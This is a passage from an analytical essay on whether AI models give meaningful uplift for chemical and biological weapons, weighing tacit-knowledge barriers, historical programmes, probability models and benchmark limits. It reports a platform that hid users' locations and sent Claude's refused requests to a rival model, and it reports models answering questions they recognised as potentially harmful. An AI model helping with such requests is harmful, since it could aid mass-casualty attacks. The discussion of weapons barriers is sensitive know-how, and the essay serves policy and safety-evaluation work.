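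A sensible policy could use both a fixed baseline, to judge when the total danger has grown enough to call for protections somewhere, and a comparison with current rivals, to judge how much one company's protections would achieve. If the total danger is high and one company's protections would achieve almost nothing, there is still a problem, but it belongs to governments or the industry as a whole.

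The companies' written thresholds mostly avoid this problem, because OpenAI's 2021 baseline and the 2023 baseline in Anthropic's CB-2 don't move when a rival releases something new. But the comparison becomes more hypothetical every year, because the people testers recruit have lived with later technology.

### Who asks

If public information were as good as a model, people who already have that information would have little reason to go out of their way to use one. In September 2026, Anthropic published five cases in which biologists in regions where it doesn't offer its service had used Claude for work that could support either medicine or weapons. Four of the five had links to a state or its military. Anthropic did not name the institutions or countries, and said it was not claiming that the scientists intended harm.

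In the first case, from May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work would be done at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists and disguised where they were. When Claude refused a request, the platform could send it to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days, and Claude later helped edit papers from the same line of research.

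The classifiers did not stop most of the other work. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how a bird flu virus adapts to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models limited this researcher to its weakest ones, and the company judged that the help was mainly clerical, covering data analysis and study design. Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application for research on viruses related to smallpox. Two other researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins with little interference. Anthropic says it designed the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, but these were experts working on new compounds.

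The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) has a stronger headline than the cases it describes support. Anthropic itself says that they are not evidence of an imminent biological threat that Claude has made worse. In a separate 30-day sweep of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Outsiders can't check any of this, and Anthropic concludes that companies should offer advanced biological abilities only to verified users, which suits its own plans. Andy Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, goes further and wants to deny such models to researchers in Russia, China and North Korea.

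The cases show demand for Claude among trained virologists, who had laboratories and journals but still went to some trouble to reach it. They evidently got something from it that they didn't get from the literature. Most of the help Anthropic describes is labour rather than secret knowledge, and the availability argument doesn't address labour. But saving a scientist a week on a grant application is much less serious than helping a state build a weapon it couldn't otherwise have built. The platform's use of a competitor's model also supports using rival models as a baseline, because at least some of these users had an alternative to Claude.

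There is better evidence about people who are clearly not ordinary scientists. On 10 July 2026, the Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy published a study by Antonia Juelich of how the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram uses AI. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members, who said that both main factions used chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, to support their work on weapons, plan operations and review them afterwards. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* reports that most of the use they described dates from 2023 and 2024. The weapons in these accounts are explosives and other conventional arms.

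Some of the former fighters did claim that AI had made them more effective. Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes one who told Juelich that "trial and error can kill you" and said that AI gave them accuracy instead. A former commander credited chatbots with more powerful explosives. These claims are evidence against the idea that attackers like these already had all the information they could use. Other extremists seem to value chatbots too, since researchers at Moonshot, an organisation that counters online threats, told DW that they had seen extremists share prompts and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions.

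But the fighters' use of chatbots doesn't prove uplift. Juelich's interviews had no comparison group, and couldn't have had one, so nobody knows how the same fighters would have done with only the manuals, videos and experienced bomb-makers that armed groups relied on before chatbots existed. Interviews also can't show that the advice was correct, since a fighter may credit a chatbot for an improvement that came from practice. And people use tools that save a little effort as readily as tools that let them do something new. Experience with explosives also may not carry over to biology, where a beginner has much more to learn before anything works.

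## The argument that skill and materials, not information, are the barrier

Many critics of these tests accept that a model can explain biology better than a search engine can. But they argue that past attackers failed because they lacked practical skill, laboratories or materials, none of which a chatbot supplies. If the critics are right, a model could answer every test question correctly and still give an attacker little help.

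Skill and materials are separate obstacles, though, and one of the leading scholars of the first doesn't think much of the second.

### Know-how that is hard to put into words

The philosopher Michael Polanyi described tacit knowledge by saying that "we can know more than we can tell". *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) divides it into three types, following the sociologist Harry Collins. Weak tacit knowledge is what someone could write down but hasn't. People learn somatic tacit knowledge with their hands. Collective tacit knowledge develops when experts from different fields work together.

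To judge what a model might add, it helps to sort the same know-how by how a learner could get it.

Some of this know-how is missing from the literature only because nobody wrote it down. Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye (2014), in *Restricted Science*, describe an experiment published in 2010 in which one step failed for two years, until the scientist responsible wanted to give up. The published article covered these difficulties in two sentences. A fuller account would have spared the next team some of the trouble, and a model could learn from it as easily as a person could.

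Other know-how depends on what has just gone wrong, so a learner gets it by describing the problem to someone with experience. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* calls such diagnosis an essential skill that nobody can learn from a textbook alone. A model can give this kind of advice, and troubleshooting benchmarks test how well it does so. But an adviser can work only with what the learner notices. In Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, describes biologists who can see that their cells look happy but can't say what they mean by it. A beginner who can't see the difference won't report it. A photograph might show the model some of what the beginner missed, but it can't show how something felt.

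The rest comes only with practice. In the same project from 2010, two scientists sat next to each other and carried out one delicate procedure with the same materials. One got 2,000 successes and the other got 20, although he thought he was doing exactly what his colleague did. No adviser could have told him what to change, because neither scientist knew. But 20 successes would be more than enough for someone who needed only one, so the lack of skill would stop only someone who needed a high yield.

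Collective knowledge doesn't fit well under any of these headings, because no single person has it. When a team breaks up, its members keep their own skills but tend to lose the ability to do what they did together.

### A factory with full instructions

The argument that these barriers stopped past weapons programmes comes largely from Ouagrham-Gormley, who interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists, and Kathleen Vogel, a professor at Arizona State University. Their best-known example is a Soviet factory at Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan.

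In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ouagrham-Gormley describes how a Russian institute that had designed an anthrax weapon sent a factory extensive written procedures and samples, but the factory's staff couldn't make it work. Producing the weapon there took five years, and the staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the institute came to work alongside them. Even then, adapting the process to the factory's equipment, people and surroundings took three more years of testing, and the final weapon differed slightly from the institute's design.

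In *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, Vogel also studied Soviet production in Kazakhstan. She concluded that a militarily useful biological weapon is "not merely reducible to money, recipes, equipment, and infrastructure", and that the missing skills lay in the experience of the people who had done the work.

Stepnogorsk is a strong example because the factory had almost everything a policymaker would want to keep from an attacker. Other programmes were slow too. Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea that leading Soviet virologists needed about five years to learn weapons work at a new institute, with experienced weapons scientists training them. She said American scientists, who started from nothing, estimated that they had needed about two decades. She counts only the United States and the Soviet Union as having succeeded.

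Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that a programme's success depends heavily on how managers organise the work, and that secrecy makes this harder by limiting how far knowledge can spread within the programme. She finds the same problem in small efforts, including those of South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo.

There are at least three reasons to be careful in applying this history to AI. Military programmes wanted large quantities of reliable weapons, but a terrorist group might settle for much less. The programmes ended before modern laboratory tools and long before chatbots. Revill and Jefferson, whose work on tacit knowledge Jefferson's later article draws on, already thought that information and communications technology had partly eroded some of this knowledge.

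The third reason is that Ouagrham-Gormley's account doesn't separate two kinds of help the visitors to Stepnogorsk may have given, advice that they could have given by telephone and skills that they had to demonstrate. A model could replace only the advice. If having someone to answer questions closed most of the gap, Stepnogorsk is a reason to take seriously models that can troubleshoot.

Ouagrham-Gormley would disagree with that reading. She thinks analysts define tacit knowledge too narrowly, as a collection of laboratory tips that a better tool could turn into text. She also doubts that a novice can use a model's tips safely, because someone who needs the help can't tell when it is wrong. Novices can't check a human adviser either, and they still learn, but a mentor at the bench will usually notice when their own advice has failed.

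Like the history, evidence about beginners suggests that skill is a barrier, at least for people short of time. Jefferson and colleagues cite studies of iGEM, a competition in which undergraduates engineer living cells under the guidance of senior academics. One student planned to do some laboratory work but gave it up after a few weeks because there wasn't enough time to both learn the basics and apply them. An attacker may have more time than the competition allows, but probably won't have senior academics to guide them.

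### Equipment, materials and secrecy

The second barrier is physical access. Ho and Berg quote virologists who say that making synthetic viruses requires well-equipped laboratories that are expensive to run and "difficult to acquire without being noticed". As far as Ho and Berg could tell in 2025, developers' tests covered physical access only marginally. A planning trial may ask participants how they would get access to a laboratory, but describing this is much easier than doing it.

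The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* says that many assessments concentrate on the design stage, where AI could well help. But people still have to test their designs repeatedly in the real world, which the paper calls "a significant pinch point". A model that speeds up design may therefore only bring people to this difficult step sooner.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a widely used multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, gives three reasons for testing knowledge even if equipment and materials are the "true" bottleneck. Laboratory automation and outsourcing may ease that bottleneck in future. Some kinds of knowledge help people get around it. Knowledge of a more dangerous agent also raises the expected harm, even if the chance of success stays low. The second reason seems the strongest, because an obstacle that people can get around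 with information is partly a lack of information. Ho and Berg add that many people already have access to suitable laboratories, legally or otherwise.

Ouagrham-Gormley agrees with the test designers that materials are not the main barrier. She thinks the emphasis on materials comes from nuclear weapons, which require rare and closely guarded ones. Most equipment for biology has civilian uses and is sold openly, so in her view the barrier is knowledge. She thinks export controls help, but mainly because they force a covert programme to combine equipment from mismatched sources, which requires more experiments and exposes gaps in its staff's knowledge. Critics can therefore use her history to argue that skill is a barrier, but it doesn't support their claim about materials.

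Both barriers are also much lower for someone who already works in a laboratory, because they have some of the hand skills, a place to work and an ordinary reason to be there. The sceptic can reply with the previous section's argument, that this person could already find the information. Together, the two arguments cover complete novices, who lack the skill, and experts, who already know anything a model could tell them. They are much less convincing about people with some laboratory experience in the wrong field, a group that would include some of the attackers that the CB-1 and High thresholds describe.

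### A bomb-maker who learned from the internet

Brent and McKelvey (2025) dispute the skill argument in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND paper. They think safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier create a false sense of security.

Brent and McKelvey's main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who built and used a bomb in 2011. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, summarises their account. The man had no real scientific training and worked alone from online sources. He obtained what he needed, carried out difficult chemistry and assembled a working device. Written instructions weren't enough by themselves, and he repeatedly had to work out why something had failed and choose between alternatives. Brent and McKelvey claim that his chemistry was easily more complex than laboratory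 work with animal viruses.

They use this to draw up a list of "elements of success", the things a person has to manage in any technical project, and argue that a model can put guidance on each into words. They then questioned three models from 2024 about a laboratory task with a virus and judged the guidance accurate. These conversations show that the models could explain the task, but not that a novice could have carried it out.

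The Norwegian case shows that someone can do difficult technical work without a teacher. It doesn't show how often people succeed, because we heard of him only because he did. The case would look the same whether he was the one success among ten equally determined people or among 1,000, but skill would be a modest barrier if ten had tried and a formidable one if 1,000 had.

*Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* reports that one study of Aum Shinrikyo suggested biological weapons take more tacit knowledge than chemical ones, while other scholars think tacit knowledge matters in every science. Collins has found it even in the use of bread machines. Brent and McKelvey's comparison of complexity doesn't settle which kind of weapon takes more tacit knowledge, because a procedure with few steps can be harder to describe than one with many if it depends on touch. Living material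 also varies in ways that chemicals don't.

He did all this without a language model, so his case is good evidence about whether a person can learn from text, but it doesn't show whether a model adds anything to the text. A critic who believes that the information is already available could cite him too.

### How experts rate hands-on skill

Brent and McKelvey disagree with Ouagrham-Gormley partly over the definition of tacit knowledge. They define know-how as tacit only until someone puts it into words, so each tip a model can give makes the barrier smaller. Ouagrham-Gormley thinks that some know-how will never be put into words and that a weapons programme can't do without it. How much know-how is of this kind, and how much of it a small attack would need, are questions of fact.

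In *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, Donoughe reports an early answer from SecureBio, whose AI group he was then leaving. The group has found that scientists tend to overestimate how hard it is to put their knowledge into readable form, and he concludes that tacit knowledge matters less than many people think. He gives no figures, and SecureBio makes the tests that this conclusion would support. His claim is also mostly about scientists' thinking, which he expects AI might take over almost entirely, rather than their manual skill.

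In one SecureBio experiment, a laboratory robot followed a procedure written by an AI model and completed a step of genetic work. For that step, the obstacle became access to the robot rather than manual skill.

Ho and Berg accept that written tests can't measure hands-on skill, but say expert virologists don't seem to rank it far above other obstacles. They add that there are other kinds of tacit knowledge, so a high score on a troubleshooting test should still worry people who see tacit knowledge as the main barrier. This seems right, although hands-on skill could be indispensable even if experts don't rank it far above other obstacles.

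Expert opinion may not be a good guide here. Ouagrham-Gormley says that when she asked former weapons scientists whether terrorists could make such a weapon, they first told her it was easy. They changed their minds when she had them go through the work stage by stage and they remembered how much a person would have to know. Donoughe thinks scientists make the opposite mistake and exaggerate how hard their knowledge is to pass on. Watching people try is a better way to find out, as the non-profit Active Site did with novices in a laboratory.

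### A chain of three stages

Even if everyone agreed on how hard each obstacle was, they would still need a way to combine those judgments into an estimate of the overall risk. Anthropic wrote in its safety document for Claude Opus 4 that it wasn't sure how uplift on a test translates into the real world, and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model (quoted in Ho and Berg). Peppin and colleagues complained in 2024 that the available evidence included no detailed model of how better information raises the risk across the whole chain of steps to an attack.

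Help with planning can make an attack more likely to succeed even if the laboratory work stays just as hard. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of getting through planning, a 5% chance of getting through the laboratory work and a 10% chance of using the result successfully, and that these stages are independent. The chance of getting through all three is 20% × 5% × 10%, or 0.1%. If an AI model doubles the chance at the planning stage to 40% and changes nothing else, the total doubles to 0.2%.

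A sceptic can point out that 998 attackers in 1,000 still fail. Even a model that made planning certain to succeed would raise the overall success rate only to 0.5%, so better information can have only a limited effect. Making the laboratory work certain to succeed would raise the rate to 2%. On these numbers, a government with a limited budget should worry more about whatever makes laboratory work easier.

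A defender of testing can point out that the overall chance of success did double. The hard stage keeps that chance low, but it doesn't cancel the help given at another stage unless the chance of passing the hard stage is practically zero. If 10,000 people tried, the model would raise the expected number of successes from 10 to 20, and each could kill thousands. If only ten people tried, the expected number would go from 0.01 to 0.02. The two sides could agree on the chance of success at every stage and still disagree because they expect different numbers of attackers.

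The total chance of success changes if attackers can try again, or if the same people tend to succeed at every stage. The table shows it for each case.

| Assumption | No model | Planning chance doubled | Laboratory chance doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One try at each stage, stages independent | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Up to ten tries at each stage | 23% | 26% | 38% |
| The same people succeed at every stage | 5% | 5% | 10% |

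Ten tries at each stage raise the total from 0.1% to 23%, far more than any doubling does. They also make help with planning less valuable, because most attackers would eventually get the plan right. Materials and secrecy matter most here, because each new try uses up supplies and gives somebody another chance to notice.

The second row assumes that each try has the same chance of success as the first, which is generous to the attacker because a person who lacks a skill may fail ten times for the same reason. With help from someone who can explain what went wrong, each of those tries might have a real chance of success. So a model that is good at troubleshooting could help an attacker more than its effect on a single try suggests, and a short trial might miss this.

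In the last row, the 5% who can do the laboratory work can also do everything else. The total who succeed is therefore 50 times what it was when the stages were independent, but doubling the number who can plan adds nobody. If the sceptic is right that people with practical skills can already find the information, this row is closer to the truth than the first.

A model could also help at every stage. If it raised each chance in the first row by half, the total would more than triple, to about 0.34%, but a test of any one stage would show an uplift of only 1.5x.

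Errors can also carry over from one stage to the next. Suppose the model doubles the share of attackers with a convincing plan from 20% to 40%, but half of these plans contain a mistake that a novice can't see and that will ruin the laboratory work. The total falls back to 0.1%. A planning trial would still show a doubling if the graders missed the mistakes.

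## How chemical weapons differ from biological ones

Most companies' thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons together, but the early trials of AI assistance tested only biology. The results of those trials don't carry over to chemistry, because the two kinds of weapon do harm in different ways and an attacker faces different obstacles in making them.

### Harm and quantity

A contagious virus copies itself in the people it infects. Suppose an attacker infects ten people and each case leads to two more. After ten rounds, more than 20,000 people will have caught the disease. A chemical agent doesn't copy itself, so to harm ten times as many people, an attacker needs roughly ten times as much of it, and has to make, hide and move it all.

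Chemical and biological weapons differ most when the biological weapon is a contagious disease. Anthrax comes from a bacterium but rarely spreads between people, and toxins, which are poisons that living things make, don't replicate at all. The amount released limits an attack with either, as it does a chemical attack.

Controls on materials matter because the harm a chemical weapon can do depends heavily on its quantity. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, requires governments to monitor certain chemicals, including some precursors (the ingredients of an agent). *The WMDP Benchmark* divides the route to a chemical attack into five stages, from getting materials to using the weapon, and points out that the attacker must complete all of them without alerting police or regulators. The attacker can't rely on the big chemical suppliers and would usually have to work outside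 a regulated laboratory, where much of the chemistry is harder. An attacker who wants to do more harm has to obtain more material, which creates more chances of being detected.

Control lists give less protection against compounds that don't count as chemical weapons. One participant in the discussion of the LessWrong forum post *It's time we took chem out of chem bio* accepts that the amount produced and released limits most chemical threats, but adds that many compounds that matter wouldn't necessarily count as chemical weapons.

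Anthropic gives two reasons for starting with biology. A virus could spread far beyond its first target, and biotechnology has become cheaper and more standardised, so getting materials is less of an obstacle. The company's ASL-3 protections also covered chemical weapons when it first switched them on, but it says biology was a major initial focus of both its tests and its safeguards.

Putting biology first could make sense even if chemical attacks are much easier. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one biological attempt in 10,000 succeeds and kills a million people, while one chemical attempt in 100 succeeds and kills 100. The expected toll is 100 deaths per biological attempt and one per chemical attempt. A model that doubled both chances of success would do 100 times as much damage through biology, unless chemical attempts were far more common. But if only one biological attempt in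 ten million succeeded, its expected toll would fall to 0.1 deaths and chemistry would be the bigger worry. Nobody has measured the real chance, so the case for putting biology first depends on a guess about a very rare event.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried both chemical and biological weapons in the 1990s. It had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, and estimates of its wealth range from $300 million to more than $1 billion. Much of what we know about its weapons work comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), which draws on interviews and correspondence with the cult's former leaders. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that study, summarises its material on biological weapons in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

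Aum's biological programme failed completely, although the man in charge had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a doctor. From 1990 the cult tried to produce botulinum toxin and later anthrax, and in and around Tokyo it released large amounts of what it produced. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, including members who accidentally exposed themselves. The cult released the toxin even though tests on mice had given no clear sign that it worked. Bleek thinks the most likely explanation is that Aum never had a dangerous strain of either bacterium.

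The cult worked on chemical weapons alongside biological ones, and eventually instead of them. It made the nerve agent sarin and killed people with it several times, most notoriously on the Tokyo underground in March 1995. Sources agree much more closely on the deaths in that attack than on the injuries. Zanders (1999), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, counts 13 dead and more than 5,500 injured, while the glossary published with Bleek's article gives 12 dead and 1,039 injured.

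According to Bleek, Aum Shinrikyo's leader concluded from his failures that Americans had deliberately exaggerated bioterrorism to get groups like his to waste their time. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, instead concluded that killing large numbers of people with biological weapons is considerably harder than many had claimed.

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led the 2011 study, attributed the difference to the skills each programme needed. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes him as saying that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while in chemistry, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe". If he is right, a lack of information didn't hold back Aum's chemists, and a language model would have added little. But a model might help an untrained person more in chemistry than in biology, because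 less of the work depends on touch. A written test would then be a better guide to real ability in chemistry than in biology, though developers have tested chemistry less.

In biology, the case supports both sides. Aum had scientific training, money and access to published research, and still failed, which suggests that information wasn't enough. But an adviser who asked the right questions might have caught the problem with the strains, and a model could do the same. That might not have helped much, since Bleek thinks the cult would probably have failed at one of several later stages anyway, and a group that ignores its own test results may also ignore a model's advice.

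Aum's record alone can't show how much harder biological weapons are to make than chemical ones. The cult's biological agents came from bacteria, but the head of the programme had trained in virology and, according to Bleek, lacked tacit knowledge of bacteria. Bleek blames the cult's bungling as much as the difficulty of the work. A more careful group with a bacteriologist might have got further.

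### The chemical tests

The chemistry part of the WMDP benchmark has 408 multiple-choice questions. The biology part has 1,273, according to *ICCU* (2026), a paper on making models forget hazardous knowledge. If we treat the questions as a random sample of the subject, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about five percentage points in chemistry and under three in biology.

At least two experts from different organisations checked every question in *The WMDP Benchmark*, and two more judged whether each biology or chemistry question was too sensitive to publish. A program marks the model's answers by comparing the chosen letter with the key. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) still applies all 408 questions to a new model, but warns that they don't test whether the model would give dangerous help in a conversation or could carry out a task with several steps.

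WMDP's team checked whether its public questions were a fair substitute for more sensitive ones, but only in biology. Two models scored about the same on the public biology questions as on 122 that the team had removed as too sensitive, which gives the biology questions some support that the chemistry questions lack. The team also left chemistry out of its experiments on removing hazardous knowledge from models, because it wasn't sure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to the models' general abilities.

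The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. The institute wrote more than 280 open-ended questions each for chemistry and biology and gave them to people with relevant PhDs or equivalent experience, who scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. Its description of this baseline doesn't include how many people took part. The best models beat the biology baseline by about 60%, which works out to a score of roughly 61%. For chemistry, the institute says only that performance is "quickly catching up".

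Comparisons with these baselines can mislead because the chemistry baseline is higher. A perfect score would be 2.1 times the chemistry baseline but 2.6 times the biology one, so a model that knew both subjects equally well could still look less impressive in chemistry. The institute also compared novices who had a model with novices who had only the internet, but the task was biological, writing a procedure for a virus.

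ChemSafetyBench is much larger, with more than 30,000 questions on the properties, legal status and synthesis of chemicals. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) calls ChemSafetyBench's findings provisional because the benchmark hasn't yet passed peer review.

No known controlled trial has had people carry out chemical work, or plan a chemical attack, with and without a model. The closest evidence comes from part of DualChem, a benchmark that Scale AI built with the US government's CAISI (since renamed CAISSI). *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% on its tasks without a model and about 48% with one, an uplift of 16 percentage points, or 1.5x.

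This is the best evidence so far that models help people with the relevant chemistry, and its participants had roughly the training that the CB-1 and High thresholds describe. But Sehwag doesn't say in the announcement how many people took part, how Scale assigned them to groups, or whether those without a model could search the internet. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes uplift as help beyond what a person already knows. If Scale measured it that way, some of the 16 points may reflect help that people could have got from a search engine.

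DualChem has 600 questions, written by chemists and reviewed by evaluators with PhDs. More than 30 models answering alone averaged about 50%, and the best reached about 67%. So people with a model in the trial did no better than the average model alone. They may have used a weak model or distrusted good advice. If the model was strong, the trial may understate how much it could help a more practised user.

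The questions are deliberately ambiguous, so the same request could come from a student or an attacker. Models often identified that a question could serve a harmful purpose but usually answered it anyway. Their ratings of each question's danger agreed only weakly with experts' ratings. Scale concludes that refusals alone may not be enough protection. This seems right, though a company might reasonably want its model to answer ambiguous questions.

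FedScoop reports that the government chose chemistry as the subject, which suggests that officials saw a need for more testing there. Scale has kept the questions private so that developers can't train models on them.

The companies' system cards, which are their safety documents for each model, contain less about chemistry. Anthropic reports one finding on "chemical and biological risks" for Claude Sonnet 5, that the model offers limited uplift. The *Claude Fable 5* card also gives a joint verdict, that the model has CB-1 abilities but falls short of CB-2. It describes this judgement as much less clear than for earlier models. Readers can't tell from a joint verdict how much of the evidence came from chemistry or how many chemists assessed it, although an outside review of Mythos 5.1 does state how many chemistry experts it had.

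Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, lists three OpenAI tests that were new to him. The first uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics to test whether the model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. In the second, the model has to propose new methods in computational biology, and the third simulates laboratory work on harmless organisms. All three are biological, but Turner was writing only about biology, so his list doesn't show how much chemistry OpenAI tested.

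### One threshold for both

A joint threshold has some practical advantages. Toxins and many laboratory techniques fall between chemistry and biology. Scale's research lead gave FedScoop the example of a DualChem question about making a protein, which a biologist might equally well ask. A company with two thresholds would have to decide where each such question belongs, and an attacker could exploit any gap between them.

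But the wording of the thresholds fits biological weapons better. Anthropic compares the damage in its CB-2 threshold with that of COVID-19, which killed millions of people. A weapon that doesn't replicate could hardly do even that much harm, so CB-2 is a biological threshold in practice. OpenAI tracks only severe harms, such as death or grave injury for thousands of people. The Tokyo attack killed 13, so it would meet that standard only if thousands of the people it injured were gravely hurt. A company could follow these definitions and still decide that help with an attack on that scale doesn't count.

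The uneven evidence matters less if a company protects against both kinds of weapon as soon as it can't rule out biological uplift, because it then doesn't need to prove anything about chemistry. This rule is cautious as long as models become dangerous in biology first, which fits the UK institute's finding that chemistry scores were behind biology scores. However, it also restricts legitimate chemists. The Irish Times reported in September 2026 that Anthropic's Fable passed "most requests related to biology and chemistry" to an older model.

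A verdict of low risk for both chemical and biological weapons is harder to justify, because a model that does badly on virology might still be good at chemistry, particularly if Danzig is right that trained people can work from a recipe. If a company has tested mostly biology, a finding of "limited uplift" for both subjects is weak evidence about chemistry. One threshold can reasonably trigger protections for both, but a company that wants to rule out both dangers should test each subject and publish the results separately. The chemistry tests would include a trial with an internet-only group and enough participants to detect a modest effect.

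## What question-and-answer tests can and cannot show

Benchmarks are the cheapest of the four kinds of test, and developers rely on them heavily. Leading models now score higher than specialists on several biology benchmarks. How much this should worry us depends on what the questions cover and on how often a harmless model would do just as well.

### Three biology benchmarks

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions about laboratory work with viruses. A typical question describes an experiment that has gone wrong, often with an image, and lists possible explanations or remedies. The questions draw on tacit knowledge, and SecureBio meant the answers to be impossible to look up. Ho and Berg report that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

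The experts' score is low partly because the marking is strict. A question can list up to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it identifies every correct one. Suppose a question has five statements and an expert gets each one right 74% of the time. If those judgements are independent, the expert will get the whole question right only 22% of the time. A model that got each statement right just over 90% of the time would score 61%. So a model can score nearly three times as high as the experts while being only moderately more accurate on each statement.

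LAB-Bench was made by FutureHouse, which wants to automate scientific research. It has 2,457 questions in eight categories, including finding facts in papers and databases, reading figures and working with DNA sequences. According to *LAB-Bench*, most science benchmarks measure knowledge, while this one is meant to measure whether a model can do research tasks. Ho and Berg find some of those tasks artificial. In one part, the question writers inserted errors into published procedures for the model to spot, but an attacker could look up the correct procedure.

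WMDP-Bio is the biology part of the WMDP test of hazardous knowledge. Ho and Berg compare many of its questions to a science quiz. The questions may be like this because its makers wanted a tool for removing knowledge from models rather than a test of practical skill. Ho and Berg consider the VCT much more informative about risk than either of the other two tests. That seems right, because a beginner is more likely to need help with a failed experiment than with textbook facts.

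Bryce Cai, who works on biology benchmarks at SecureBio, says in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that each benchmark should measure a single ability, so that a set of them can cover the abilities a particular kind of attack would need. He accepts that the VCT is "pretty limited" because the model answers once and the conversation ends.

### Current scores

The newest VCT result is for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports a score of about 61%, compared with 21.6% for experts and roughly 58% for GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio tested a version without the biological classifiers and left refused questions out of the score, so the result reflects the model's knowledge and not how much of it a customer could get.

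GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61% on VCT-v2, a revision that makes it harder to succeed through shortcuts. If the model had been exploiting patterns in the original questions, its score should have fallen, unless the new questions were easier in some other way. The model did slightly better than earlier ones on a test of practical work with human pathogens, but worse on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge.

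A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer separate them. Ho and Berg judged in June 2025 that WMDP and LAB-Bench were largely saturated and that the VCT was not. Their judgment may hold for only some parts of LAB-Bench, since in a later study, 2025 models working alone got only about 60% of a sample of its questions right.

The VCT may be closer to saturation than a score of 61% suggests. Hindustan Times reported in May 2026 that the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, about the same as teams of top virologists. The best score hardly changed between May and December, although the testers may have used different settings. Models may have stopped improving at this kind of question, or some of the remaining questions may have faulty or disputed answers. In any case, describing a model as "better than an expert virologist" no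 longer distinguishes it from other leading models.

### Ruling danger out and ruling it in

A model won't help a novice much if it can't work out why an experiment failed. So a model that is dangerous because it could coach novices should do well on the VCT. But a harmless model could do well too, because getting someone through months of laboratory work takes more than correct answers to well-posed questions. The models in Active Site's wet-lab trial came from a generation that already beat experts on the VCT, yet they gave novices no significant help. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that the models often gave incorrect advice.

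Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that a model is dangerous after each test result. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is dangerous. Suppose also that 90% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones beat experts on a benchmark. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous, and 90 of those beat the experts. Of the 900 harmless models, 540 also beat them. If the company's model beats the experts, the chance that it is dangerous rises from 10% to about 14% (90 out of 630). If it does not, the chance falls to about 3% (10 out of 370).

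A high score barely changes the company's view of whether a model is dangerous, because dangerous models are only 1.5 times as likely as harmless ones to get one. A low score is stronger evidence, because harmless models are four times as likely as dangerous ones to get one. The same benchmark can therefore be a reasonable way to rule out danger but a poor way to confirm it.

The advantage disappears if testers do a poor job of drawing out the model's abilities, or if almost every model does well. In the table, the starting point stays at 10% and the other numbers change.

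| Share of models that beat experts | Chance of danger after a high score | Chance of danger after a low score | Share of all models with a low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of dangerous, 60% of harmless | 14% | 3% | 37% |
| Weak prompting: 60% of dangerous, 40% of harmless | 14% | 7% | 58% |
| Near saturation: 99% of dangerous, 95% of harmless | 10% | 2% | 5% |

With weak prompting, more models get a low score, but the score is less reassuring. Near saturation, a low score would still be reassuring, but only about one model in 20 gets one, and the company learns almost nothing from testing the other 19. If every model beat the experts, the chance that a model is dangerous would stay at 10% after the test. So once a benchmark saturates, companies can no longer use it as evidence that a model is harmless, and a high score isn't evidence that the model is dangerous.

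They also lose a way to measure progress, since two models with near-maximum scores can differ greatly in how much they would help someone in a laboratory. A saturated benchmark can still be useful for weaker models. For instance, a developer could use one to test a small open-weight model or to check whether an attempt to remove hazardous knowledge had worked.

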